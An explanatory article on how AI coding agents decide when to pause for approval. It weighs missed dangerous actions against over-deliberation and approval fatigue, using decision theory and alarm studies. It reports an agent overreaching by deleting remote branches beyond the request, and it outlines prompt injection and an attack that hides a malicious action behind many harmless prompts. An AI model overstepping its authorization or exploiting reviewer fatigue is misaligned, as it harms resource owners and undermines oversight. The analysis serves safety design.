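# Missed dangerous steps versus over-deliberation and approval fatigue in AI agents

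## Two ways a safety check on an AI agent can be wrong

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions with software tools, often hundreds in a row. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the code editor Cursor, read and change files on a programmer's computer, run commands there and send requests over the internet. Most of these actions are harmless, but a few could destroy data, leak a password or disrupt a service that other people depend on. An agent therefore needs some rule for when to pause before it acts. That rule can mistakenly let a dangerous action through or hold up a harmless one. Tightening it to stop more dangerous actions usually means holding up more harmless ones too.

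### How an agent works through a task

An agent runs in a loop. As OpenAI explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the program puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model's response may call for a tool. The program runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. Each tool call is one action, or step. A user may type only four words asking Claude Code to fix failing tests, and the agent works out the steps. It might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives this sequence as an example and describes tasks that chain together dozens of actions.

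The agent can take any of these actions immediately, reason further first, or wait for the user or an automatic reviewer to decide. Further reasoning might include looking inside a folder or rereading the request. If the user decides, they receive a permission prompt, which is a request to allow or deny one action before it runs. An automatic reviewer is a separate AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user.

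The stakes detector is whatever picks out the actions that deserve a pause. It can be a fixed rule, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into risky and safe), or the agent's own judgement. Microsoft's editor VS Code uses fixed rules when it runs common read-only commands by default but requires approval for the deletion command `rm`, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. The threshold is the level of estimated risk above which the detector interrupts, so a low threshold means a strict check and many stops. Decision theory has a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of error is and on the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous.

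### Two folders that look alike

Suppose a researcher tells an agent to "clean up" a project before a colleague takes it over. The project contains two large folders, `run_tmp_1` and `run_tmp_2`. The agent made the first an hour ago as scratch space and could regenerate everything in it. The second is a network drive that looks like an ordinary project folder. Another team named it carelessly two years ago and keeps the only copy of its measurements there. The agent proposes to delete both folders, using commands that differ by one character.

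| | The check interrupts | The check lets the action run |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the shared folder (dangerous) | Caught danger: the researcher sees whose folder it is and refuses | Miss, or false negative: the other team loses its measurements |
| Deleting the scratch folder (harmless) | False alarm, or false positive: the researcher approves, a minute later than necessary | Correct pass: the folder disappears and nobody minds |

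An interruption prevents the harm only if whoever is asked refuses. If the researcher clicks "allow" without reading the prompt, the measurements are still lost, so this also counts as a miss. A prompt about the scratch folder is a false alarm even if the researcher dismisses it in a second.

If a detector assigns the same risk to both folders, any threshold will either block both deletions or allow both. To tell the deletions apart, the detector needs information that the command does not contain, such as which machine holds the folder, who else writes to it, or when the agent created it.

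Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous step. Two fit the clean-up directly. The agent may misjudge how far an action reaches, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for one that exists only for testing. Or it may be overeager and go beyond what the user asked for or authorized, which is overreach. In both cases the step can look routine because it resembles ordinary problem-solving and involves no hostile intent that a reviewer could spot. Anthropic's incident log includes an example close to the invented case. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code), and the agent matched names against a pattern and issued a deletion on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. The other two causes are prompt injection, where instructions planted in a file or web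 page redirect the agent, and a model that pursues a goal of its own.

Whether a check should block a command also depends on what the user authorized. If the researcher had written "delete `run_tmp_2`, the other team has moved out", letting the deletion run would have been correct. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user can clear an action blocked by Claude Code's automatic reviewer only by naming both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, so "clean up" would not be enough. A researcher who did mean both folders would therefore have to say so again.

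Detectors use proxies for danger, and vendors choose different ones. Claude Code's reviewer blocks deletions in a shared scratch directory like `/tmp` when the agent selects files by pattern or age instead of naming them. Codex by default counts `/tmp` as part of the agent's workspace, where it runs commands without asking, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Another default rule in Claude Code blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began. That rule would distinguish the researcher's two folders because the agent made one of them an hour ago. But it would also stop the agent from deleting last week's scratch folder, which is just as worthless.

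### Who pays for each error

A miss harms whoever owned the thing that the agent damaged, and that is often not the person using the agent. In the example it is the other team, who never used the agent and had no say in its settings. Elsewhere it might be an employer facing a large bill for cloud computing, or customers whose addresses end up on a public website. The harm varies widely in severity. In one analysis, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) graded it from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database (the live one that customers use) scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

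Much of that range depends on whether anyone can reverse the action. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can undo the change. It has no equivalent for databases, deployments and other remote systems. After a leak, a company can replace a password within the hour but cannot recall source code.

A false alarm does less harm than a missed dangerous step, but there are many more chances for one. Each check by Claude Code's own reviewer uses extra computation, because it sends part of the session's record to a second model, and adds a round trip before the action runs. Over-deliberation is the broader term for time and computation used in reasoning or asking about steps that did not need it. Delay is often worse than the extra computation, since an agent that stops to ask at seven in the evening may sit idle until morning. When Anthropic launched its automatic reviewer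 in March 2026, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it called asking first a safe default but acknowledged that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. A mistaken block by an automatic reviewer usually does less harm than a needless question to a person, because the agent receives the refusal and can try another route at once.

False alarms can also cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Alert fatigue is the same decline among clinicians, security analysts and others who face many warnings. After approving forty prompts about scratch folders, the researcher expects to approve the next one too, and may not notice that it is about `run_tmp_2`. The researcher may also turn the prompts off altogether, after which the check catches nothing. The false alarms then leave the other team unprotected as well, even though that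 team never saw a prompt.

### The permission settings that coding agents offer

Coding agents offer several ways of handling this, and users can combine some of them.

The strictest approach is to ask each time. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* describes an "Ask every time" mode for its coding agent, Agentforce Vibes, in which the agent pauses before every tool call, even to read a file. In Claude Code's Manual mode, which is less strict, the agent asks before most edits, commands and network requests. VS Code still starts in a manual mode, but other vendors have moved away from asking. Cursor stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users in May 2026, according to the change log in Cursor's *Run Modes*, though a user can get the same behaviour by choosing a list of permitted actions and leaving it empty.

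An allow rule is a user's standing permission for a class of actions, which then run without a prompt. VS Code offers to create one when the user approves an action. The rule can cover one exact command, every command that begins with the same words, a website, a file or a folder, and it can last for the session or indefinitely. A rule for `cargo test` lets the agent run one project's tests, but a rule for any command that begins with `python` lets it run almost any program. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that broad rules often remove the boundary that the review is meant to protect. A researcher who tires of the prompts and allows every `rm` command has given the agent permission to delete both folders.

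A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, without asking anyone for approval. In Codex, the operating system enforces these limits. OpenAI separates the sandbox, which determines what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. By default, Codex can write only within its workspace and has no network access. A sandbox that excluded the network drive would have protected the measurements without any judgement about what "clean up" meant, but one that covered the whole project, including the drive, would have left them exposed. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability must be configured and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

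With an automatic reviewer, a second model answers the questions that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same. The reviewer in Claude Code tells the agent why it blocked an action, so the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions with its reviewer on, and Cursor has recommended its own as the default since May 2026. In Codex and VS Code, users have to select the reviewer. Cursor acknowledges that its classifier can allow a call the user would have blocked or block one the user would have allowed.

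Finally, in bypass mode the agent runs actions without asking. Programmers call this "YOLO mode", and Codex has a `--yolo` option that removes the sandbox as well as the approvals. VS Code's version skips the prompts but keeps the sandbox if the user has turned one on. Anthropic tells users to run Claude Code this way only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host computer. By default, Claude Code still asks before a few actions, such as commands that would delete the user's entire home directory. Employers can also block the mode. GitHub gave administrators a setting to do this for its Copilot agents in June 2026, which it announced in *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026).

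### Whether more stops make people safer

People who build and use these agents disagree about how many stops are good for safety. Some want the agent to ask at every doubtful step, because answering a prompt takes a minute and the measurements may be lost for good. Vendors' manuals often lean this way. Microsoft tells users always to review a tool's parameters carefully before approving it, and Anthropic, even after making its automatic reviewer the default, still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Some users also care about who decides. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Run mode not respected*, a user objected that a checkbox on an approval prompt had changed the general setting from a list of permitted actions to automatic review. The person who replied conceded that the design was not clear enough about consent, but maintained that the reviewer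 passes only low-risk commands without further checks.

The opposing view is that stopping an agent too often makes people less safe. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this happens. Frustrated users switch to full access, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything, or write allow rules that are much too broad, or keep approving commands they do not understand because they lack the expertise or are tired. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to like this argument, since both sell agents that are worth more when they run for hours without interruption. But the argument does not come only from them. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about the industry, also thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour (*Auto mode is now the default in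 Claude Code*, 2026).

The two camps disagree about how an extra prompt affects the others. If a person reads every prompt with the same care, adding prompts can only catch more dangers, and the remaining question is how much time to spend. But if each prompt leaves less attention for the next, then past a certain number, extra prompts let through more dangerous actions than they catch. Which is closer to the truth is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a programmer who approves commands all day and an administrator who sees two prompts a week.

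Willison wants to find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, rather than rely on the prompts or the reviewer. The agent would then have no access to the shared drive when someone asked it to clean up. But restricting access can also stop things from working. Another Cursor user, in the forum thread *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, found asking every time "too annoying" and running everything "unsafe", but also wanted to avoid the sandbox because so many things failed inside it.

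## What decision theory says about where the threshold belongs

In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the standard way to set a threshold is to assign a loss to each kind of error and choose the option with the lower expected loss. The simplest version assumes that the person answering the prompts never overlooks a danger, gets tired or switches the check off. It gives a very low threshold, so the agent stops often. Dropping any of those assumptions raises the threshold, by an amount that depends on how people behave.

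### A reviewer who never misses anything

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the agent asks and the action turns out to be harmless, the reviewer has wasted a minute, so asking has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected cost is pM. Asking is cheaper when (1 − p)F is smaller than pM, which rearranges to:

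p > F / (F + M)

When a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Only the ratio matters, so the rule can be used without estimating how bad either error is on its own.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold for classifiers in general. The derivation starts from a table of costs for the four possible outcomes, like the one for the two folders in the previous section. F is the extra cost of interrupting a harmless action compared with letting it run, and M is the extra cost of letting a dangerous action run compared with stopping it. The decision with the lower expected cost is often not the one that matches the more probable answer. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. Under a 2% threshold, about 98% of the prompts right at the threshold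 will concern harmless actions, even when the detector is working correctly.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A data set on German bank loans came with a cost table that assigned 1 to refusing a good customer (the lost profit), 5 to accepting a bad one (the lost loan) and 0 to a correct decision. The two entries for refusal should have been equal, because refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is. The same mistake is easy to make with agents. If someone counts the minute saved by letting an action run as a benefit, and the minute lost to a prompt as a loss, they count the same minute twice and double F.

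The harm from a mistake also varies from one action to the next. Approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the bank should question a large payment at a lower probability of fraud than a small one. For an agent, a ratio of 50 is modest. If a prompt takes one minute and a miss destroys 40 hours of work, the ratio is 2,400 and the threshold falls to 0.04%. If a miss destroys only five minutes of work, the threshold is 17%. A single threshold for all actions would therefore produce too many prompts about scratch files and too few about production databases.

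### Evidence that overlaps

A detector has to estimate p from evidence, and harmless and dangerous actions can produce the same evidence. Signal detection theory describes this problem. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain it with glaucoma. High pressure in the eye suggests glaucoma, but in their illustration healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 on the pressure scale and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who lowers the cut-off for diagnosis finds more disease but also alarms more healthy people. Only evidence with less overlap between healthy and diseased eyes can reduce both errors at once.

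The theory also has a formula for the best cut-off, which Swets and colleagues credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a piece of evidence is among dangerous actions than among harmless ones. The detector should interrupt when:

likelihood ratio > (share of harmless actions / share of dangerous actions) × (F / M)

This is equivalent to the threshold on p, but the base rate appears as a separate term. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and M = 50F, the right-hand side is 999/50, or about 20. Suppose that deletion commands make up 30% of dangerous actions and 3% of harmless ones. Their likelihood ratio is 10, which is below 20, so deletion alone does not justify asking. The detector would also need other evidence, for example that the folder existed before the session began.

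Swets and colleagues use mammograms to show how lowering a threshold adds false alarms. In their example, following up every woman whose estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% finds 95 of every 100 cancers but alarms 50 of every 100 healthy women. The same change applied to 10,000 agent actions, 10 of them dangerous, would catch 1.5 more dangerous actions on average and interrupt about 3,000 more harmless ones. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm (M = 50F), catching those 1.5 dangerous actions justifies only 75 more false alarms.

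### A reviewer who overlooks some dangers

Real reviewers sometimes approve a dangerous action that a prompt has shown them. Let e be the share of such actions that they stop. Asking then carries a remaining risk of harm, which adds p(1 − e)M to its expected cost, and it is the cheaper choice only when:

p > F / (F + eM)

With M = 50F and a reviewer who stops 14% of the dangers shown, the threshold rises from 2% to 12.5%. (A later section covers experiments that measured how many dangers people stop.) A worse reviewer should see fewer prompts, because each prompt interrupts the work just as much but is less likely to stop a danger.

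| Cost of a miss | Threshold if the reviewer stops every danger shown | Stops 50% | Stops 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | 17% | 29% | 59% |
| 50 false alarms | 2% | 3.8% | 12.5% |
| 2,400 false alarms | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.3% |

If a miss is 2,400 times as bad as a false alarm, an agent should ask for approval of any action with more than a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, even when the reviewer stops only 14% of dangerous actions. Wasted time is therefore a weak argument against prompts about severe actions. Anyone arguing for fewer of these prompts has to show that each one reduces the attention reviewers give to later ones, or that the prompts lead users to switch the check off.

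The detector could also refuse an action outright instead of asking. Suppose refusing a harmless action carries a loss of 20F, because the user then has to do it by hand. With a perfect reviewer, refusing is never better than asking, which stops the same dangers with less loss. With M = 50F and a reviewer who stops 14% of dangerous actions, letting the action run has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is below 12.5%. Asking is best between 12.5% and about 31%, and refusing is best above that. Swets and colleagues describe law schools that use two thresholds like this. A school presumes it will admit applicants above one index score and reject those below another, and committee members read the files in between more closely.

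### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the detector flags 9 of those 10. The share of its alarms that are real depends mostly on how often it flags harmless actions. The table shows the total loss for M = 50F. With no check, the total loss would be 500F, because all 10 dangerous actions would go ahead.

| Share of harmless actions flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost, perfect reviewer | Total cost, reviewer who stops 14% |
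|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1.8% | 550F | 937F |
| 0.5% | 50 | 15% | 100F | 487F |
| 0.05% | 5 | 64% | 55F | 442F |

At these costs, a detector that catches 90% of dangers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions is worse than no check, even with a perfect reviewer. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are real, which puts the average alarm just below the threshold at which asking is worthwhile. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% makes the check clearly worthwhile with the perfect reviewer and barely worthwhile with the inattentive one. The conclusion depends on the cost of a miss. If each miss cost 2,400F, the total cost would be 24,000F with no check and about 2,900F with a perfect reviewer and the detector that has a 5% false-alarm rate.

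Designers of other warning systems faced this problem decades ago. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) explained that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings, which experience with other technologies had already shown drivers dislike. According to Swets and colleagues, aviation officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. By one estimate, a detector for plastic explosives in luggage with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced 5 million false alarms for every real bomb.

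Part of the problem was that a system that flagged everything would often have met the customer's specification. Swets and colleagues found that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and that manufacturers went along with this.

Base rates also affect how developers should read a classifier's output. If they train it on a set in which half the actions are dangerous, its probabilities are right only for that mixture. Elkan's paper includes a formula for converting them to a different base rate, which assumes that dangerous actions look the same in both settings and only their frequency changes. Suppose the classifier gives an action a 90% probability of being dangerous, or odds of 9 to 1. Where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the odds become 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. That is below the 2% threshold, so the agent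 should go ahead with the action.

### A reviewer who tires

The calculations so far treat e as fixed, which assumes that a prompt about one action doesn't affect how carefully the reviewer reads the next. Human-factors researchers have long doubted this. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that a person with an automatic alarm may do better than a person without one only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

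Turan (2026) applies the idea to coding agents in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, comparing a hypothetical guard, or stakes detector, that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Approval fatigue could make the second guard less safe, although most people would expect the extra checks to make it safer.

To study this trade-off, Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions, mostly hard cases. They include 54 ambiguous ones, such as installing a package, and 23 disguised or adversarial ones, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text. Another 12 look alarming but are harmless. Turan judged 42 actions safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 so dangerous that they should be blocked. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored the rest from 0 to 100. Turan then assigned these costs:

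| Turan's label | The guard lets the action run | The guard asks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything. The guard could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly all the safe ones too. Sonnet, a stronger Anthropic model, could safely let a few actions run. Turan acknowledges that the result depends on the 50-to-1 ratio. It also depends on the mix of actions. Letting all 125 run would incur an average penalty of about 14.5 units per action, compared with about 0.6 for asking about all of them, so even a guard that could not distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones would do best to ask every time.

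That calculation still assumes a perfect reviewer. Turan next let the reviewer's reliability, r, fall with the number of prompts already answered, ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r plays the same role as e, and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of prompts they can answer before they start to tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action through prompt 25, 80% at prompt 35, half at prompt 50, and 20% from prompt 65 onwards. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that the guard let run or the tired reviewer approved.

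| Reviewer's capacity (prompts) | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangers that get through at that share | Dangers that get through if the guard asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures count only misses, not wasted time, so in the model even someone who cared only about safety would want the guard to ask less often than it could.

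Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. No people took part, and a flatter curve would move the best share towards 100%. The formula also has no term for rest, so 125 prompts in an hour would tire the reviewer as much as 125 in a month. It assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, which Turan calls optimistic. The best shares also would not carry over to ordinary use. In this set, 83 of the 125 actions (66%) needed approval or blocking, so a perfect detector would have sent 66% to the reviewer. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the best share would be far lower.

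The general mechanism does carry over, and a rough extension of the threshold formula shows how. Past the reviewer's capacity, each extra prompt lowers the chance of stopping every later danger by some amount s, which is 0.02 in Turan's curve. If the reviewer will see D more dangers before resting, an extra prompt costs sDM in later misses on top of the wasted minute. Asking then pays only when:

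p > (F + sDM) / (F + eM)

Take a reviewer who has just reached capacity, so that e is still close to 1, with one danger still to come. Fatigue raises the threshold from 2% to about 4% when M = 50F, and from 0.04% to about 2% when M = 2,400F. Higher stakes would always justify more prompts if the reviewer did not tire, but fatigue means that they also make lost attention more harmful, so the threshold stops falling. If s were 0.0002 instead of 0.02, however, the threshold at the higher stakes would be only 0.06%, and asking often would still be right. The disagreement about whether more stops make people safer therefore depends largely on the size of s, which can be determined only by observing real reviewers.

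An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. Turan simulated this attack on a reviewer with a capacity of 25 prompts. When the guard asked about 88% of routine actions, the reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When a higher threshold reduced the share to 26%, the attack failed until the stream reached about 100 actions. With 250 harmless actions, it succeeded about 80% of the time at either threshold.

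These calculations all assume that people agree on which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The majority view matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. Because the raters were AI personas, their disagreement may partly reflect Turan's instructions, and human programmers might agree more or less. But under the threshold formula, we would expect this kind of disagreement among people who see the same evidence and weigh F and M differently.

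People can also apply very different thresholds to the same facts. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s in which 121 technicians used ultrasound to look for cracks in the same 149 metal specimens. Some technicians raised no false alarms, while others raised one for nearly every uncracked specimen. If programmers who approve agents' actions vary as much, a single threshold will be too low for some of them and too high for others.

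### Users who turn the check off

In 1988 the psychologist Robert Sorkin published an article called "Why are people turning off our alarms?" The US National Transportation Safety Board documented a serious example in its investigation of a collision involving Conrail train ENS-121. Someone had muted a warning whistle in the cab, which the board listed as a contributing cause. The main causes were that the engineer, impaired by marijuana, failed to stop at a signal, and that the train had no automatic backup device.

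False alarms are a common reason people ignore or disable warning systems. In a 1997 review of research on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley traced much of the problem to designers who had not considered the base rate when they traded false alarms against misses. According to Swets and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered collision-warning devices on airliners to be shut down because they were seriously distracting pilots and air traffic controllers.

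A simple equation shows how much this matters for agents. Let u be the share of use that takes place in bypass mode, and m the share of dangerous actions that get through when the check is on. If bypass mode stops nothing, the overall share of dangers that get through is:

(1 − u)m + u

The miss rate m depends on both the detector and the reviewer. If the detector flags 83% of dangers and the reviewer stops 84% of those, together they stop about 70% of dangers, so m is about 30%. If a quarter of use is in bypass mode, where every danger is missed, the overall miss rate is 0.75 × 30% + 25%, or 47.5%.

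Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold, so that the detector flags 95% of dangers and m falls to 20%. If nobody changes their settings, the overall miss rate drops to 40%. But the stricter check also asks about more harmless actions, and some users will switch to bypass mode in response. If u rises by more than about nine percentage points, to above roughly 34%, more dangers get through than before, even though misses have fallen by a third for people who keep the check on. Even a check that caught every danger would do worse than the original if it drove u above 47.5%.

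Some agents keep a sandbox or a few prompts even in bypass mode. If these stopped 20% of dangerous actions there, the break-even share would rise from about 34% to 37.5%. The equation assumes that dangerous actions are spread evenly across use. A high u does less harm than the equation implies if people turn on bypass mode mainly in throwaway environments with nothing valuable at risk, and more if they turn it on for long unattended jobs on their main computer. A broad allow rule has the same effect as bypass mode within one class of actions.

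How u responds to extra prompts is the hardest part to predict. Records of what users do, which a later section covers, are the best guide, but research on workplace security also suggests what to expect. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) proposed that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits of following security rules, and that organisations should manage employees' willingness to comply as they would a financial budget. It found that people follow the rules up to a certain point, after which compliance declines. *Comply or Die Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) analysed interviews with 126 employees about why they had not followed their organisations' policies, and identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

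If users of coding agents behave the same way, bypass use could stay flat while they put up with each new prompt, then climb quickly once they have had enough. A developer who tightened the check a little and saw no change in u could easily conclude that tightening it further was safe. Prompts from other software may use up the same patience, so the number of prompts a user will tolerate from an agent could depend partly on what else interrupts them.

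## Laboratory and hospital trials of alarms and warnings

Two quantities from the previous section depend on how people behave: e, the share of dangers in prompts that reviewers stop, and s, how much each further prompt lowers that share. Researchers in aviation, computer security and medicine ran experiments on similar questions well before coding agents existed. They assigned people to different alarms, usually at random, and kept everything else the same, so they could attribute differences in behaviour to the alarms.

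### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

An alarm affects people both when it sounds and when it doesn't. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting when there is no alert. For someone using an agent, compliance means treating a permission prompt as a sign of possible danger and looking into it. Reliance means doing other work while the agent runs without prompts.

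In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If a detector flags every dangerous action along with hundreds of harmless ones, its user has reason to doubt the prompts but can safely ignore the agent when no prompt appears.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance with an alarm is independent of their reliance on it. They asked 32 students to hold a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, a failure that happened in half of the 80 trials. One group worked without help, and the other three had a voice alarm. The first of these had an alarm that was always right. The second had one that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms,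 and the third had one that gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told participants in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| Alarm | Accuracy (d′) | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone tells failures from normal readings. A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing, and higher values mean better performance.

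Students whose alarm sometimes sounded falsely were less accurate than students with no alarm and took more than twice as long to respond. They failed to act on 7% of the true alarms and wrongly accepted 35% of the false ones. Students whose alarm missed some failures responded every time it sounded. They also caught 95% of the failures it missed, because they had kept watching the gauge.

False alarms also reduced reliance. The alarm prone to them never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even while it was silent, they held the target less steadily than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests they kept checking the gauge. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system. If the same happens with coding agents, needless prompts will lead some users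 to watch the agent between prompts, and they will lose much of the time the detector was supposed to save.

Each group had only seven or eight students. Misses were also easier to catch than they would be with an agent, because the gauge was always in view. A programmer who leaves an agent running overnight has no such gauge to watch, and the agent may have deleted a folder by the time they check.

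An experiment with student pilots produced results more favourable to false alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, the pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of aircraft on a collision course. One version of the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms over 80 encounters. A version with a lower threshold missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the second version, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better with it. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified because misses appear to be harmful.

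The alerts in the cockpit experiment were wrong in 20 of 80 cases, compared with 32 of 80 for the students' unreliable alarms, which may explain part of the difference. Time may also have mattered, because a collision course becomes clearer the longer a pilot watches it. Wickens and Colcombe had therefore predicted that a slower, more sceptical response might be more accurate. Someone who pauses over a deletion command can also make a more accurate decision if they use the pause to find out whose folder it is.

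Some alarms are too inaccurate to help. Wickens and Colcombe, drawing partly on Wickens and Dixon's (2007) research synthesis, put the limit at around 75% correct. Below that, people may keep relying on an alarm even when they would do better to ignore it. Consistent with this limit, Bartlett and McCarley found in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that an aid improved people's judgements when it was right 85% or 96% of the time, but not when it was right 60% of the time.

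A detector at the 75% limit might flag 75% of dangerous actions and 25% of harmless ones. About three in four of its alarms would be true in a laboratory trial where half the actions are dangerous, but only about one in 330 would be true at the previous section's base rate of one dangerous action in 1,000.

*Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduced a platform for testing security analysts, stated that intrusion detection systems often have false-alarm rates above 95%. It also noted that researchers had published few quantitative experiments on how analysts perform.

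### Warnings that people stop noticing

People can also miss a warning they would have believed, simply because they have seen it so often. Psychologists call this weakening response to repetition habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues observed it with fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and fell further after that.

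Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed the effect over five consecutive days, scanning 15 people as they viewed 260 images a day, 160 of them security warnings. People's eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Half of the warnings were polymorphic, changing their appearance with, for example, a red background or a jiggling animation, and attention to these fell more slowly.

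Since the people in the scanner had nothing at stake, Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday on their own Android phones. The app store belonged to the researchers, but they told the students it was unconnected with the study. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to delete their photos, charge purchases to their credit card, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students first had to pass a quiz on these instructions. Each student saw about 71 permission screens, more than a third of which contained a forbidden request.

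Students who always saw the same screen design refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. For students whose screen design kept changing, the share fell from 87% to 76%. Because the researchers assigned the designs at random, they could attribute the final 21-point gap to the design.

The fall of 32 percentage points over 71 screens is about 0.45 points per screen, which gives a rough estimate for s of 0.0045. With the changing design, the estimate is about 0.0015. Both lie between the two values tried in the previous section, 0.02 and 0.0002.

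Suppose a miss is 2,400 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer starts by stopping 87% of dangers, and one more danger is still to come. An s of 0.0045 then raises the best threshold for asking from about 0.05% to about 0.56%. This would remove many prompts, but the agent should still ask about any severe action with more than about a 1-in-180 chance of being dangerous. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the same s raises the threshold only from 2.2% to 2.8%.

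The estimate could be wrong in either direction. No group saw fewer screens, so the decline might partly reflect boredom with a three-week study. Students who accepted a risky app also suffered no harm, which may have taught them that the warnings didn't matter. But risky requests were common, and people might overlook a larger share of them if they appeared on only one screen in several hundred. The experiment counted only responses to risky apps, so its results do not show whether more careful students also refused more harmless ones.

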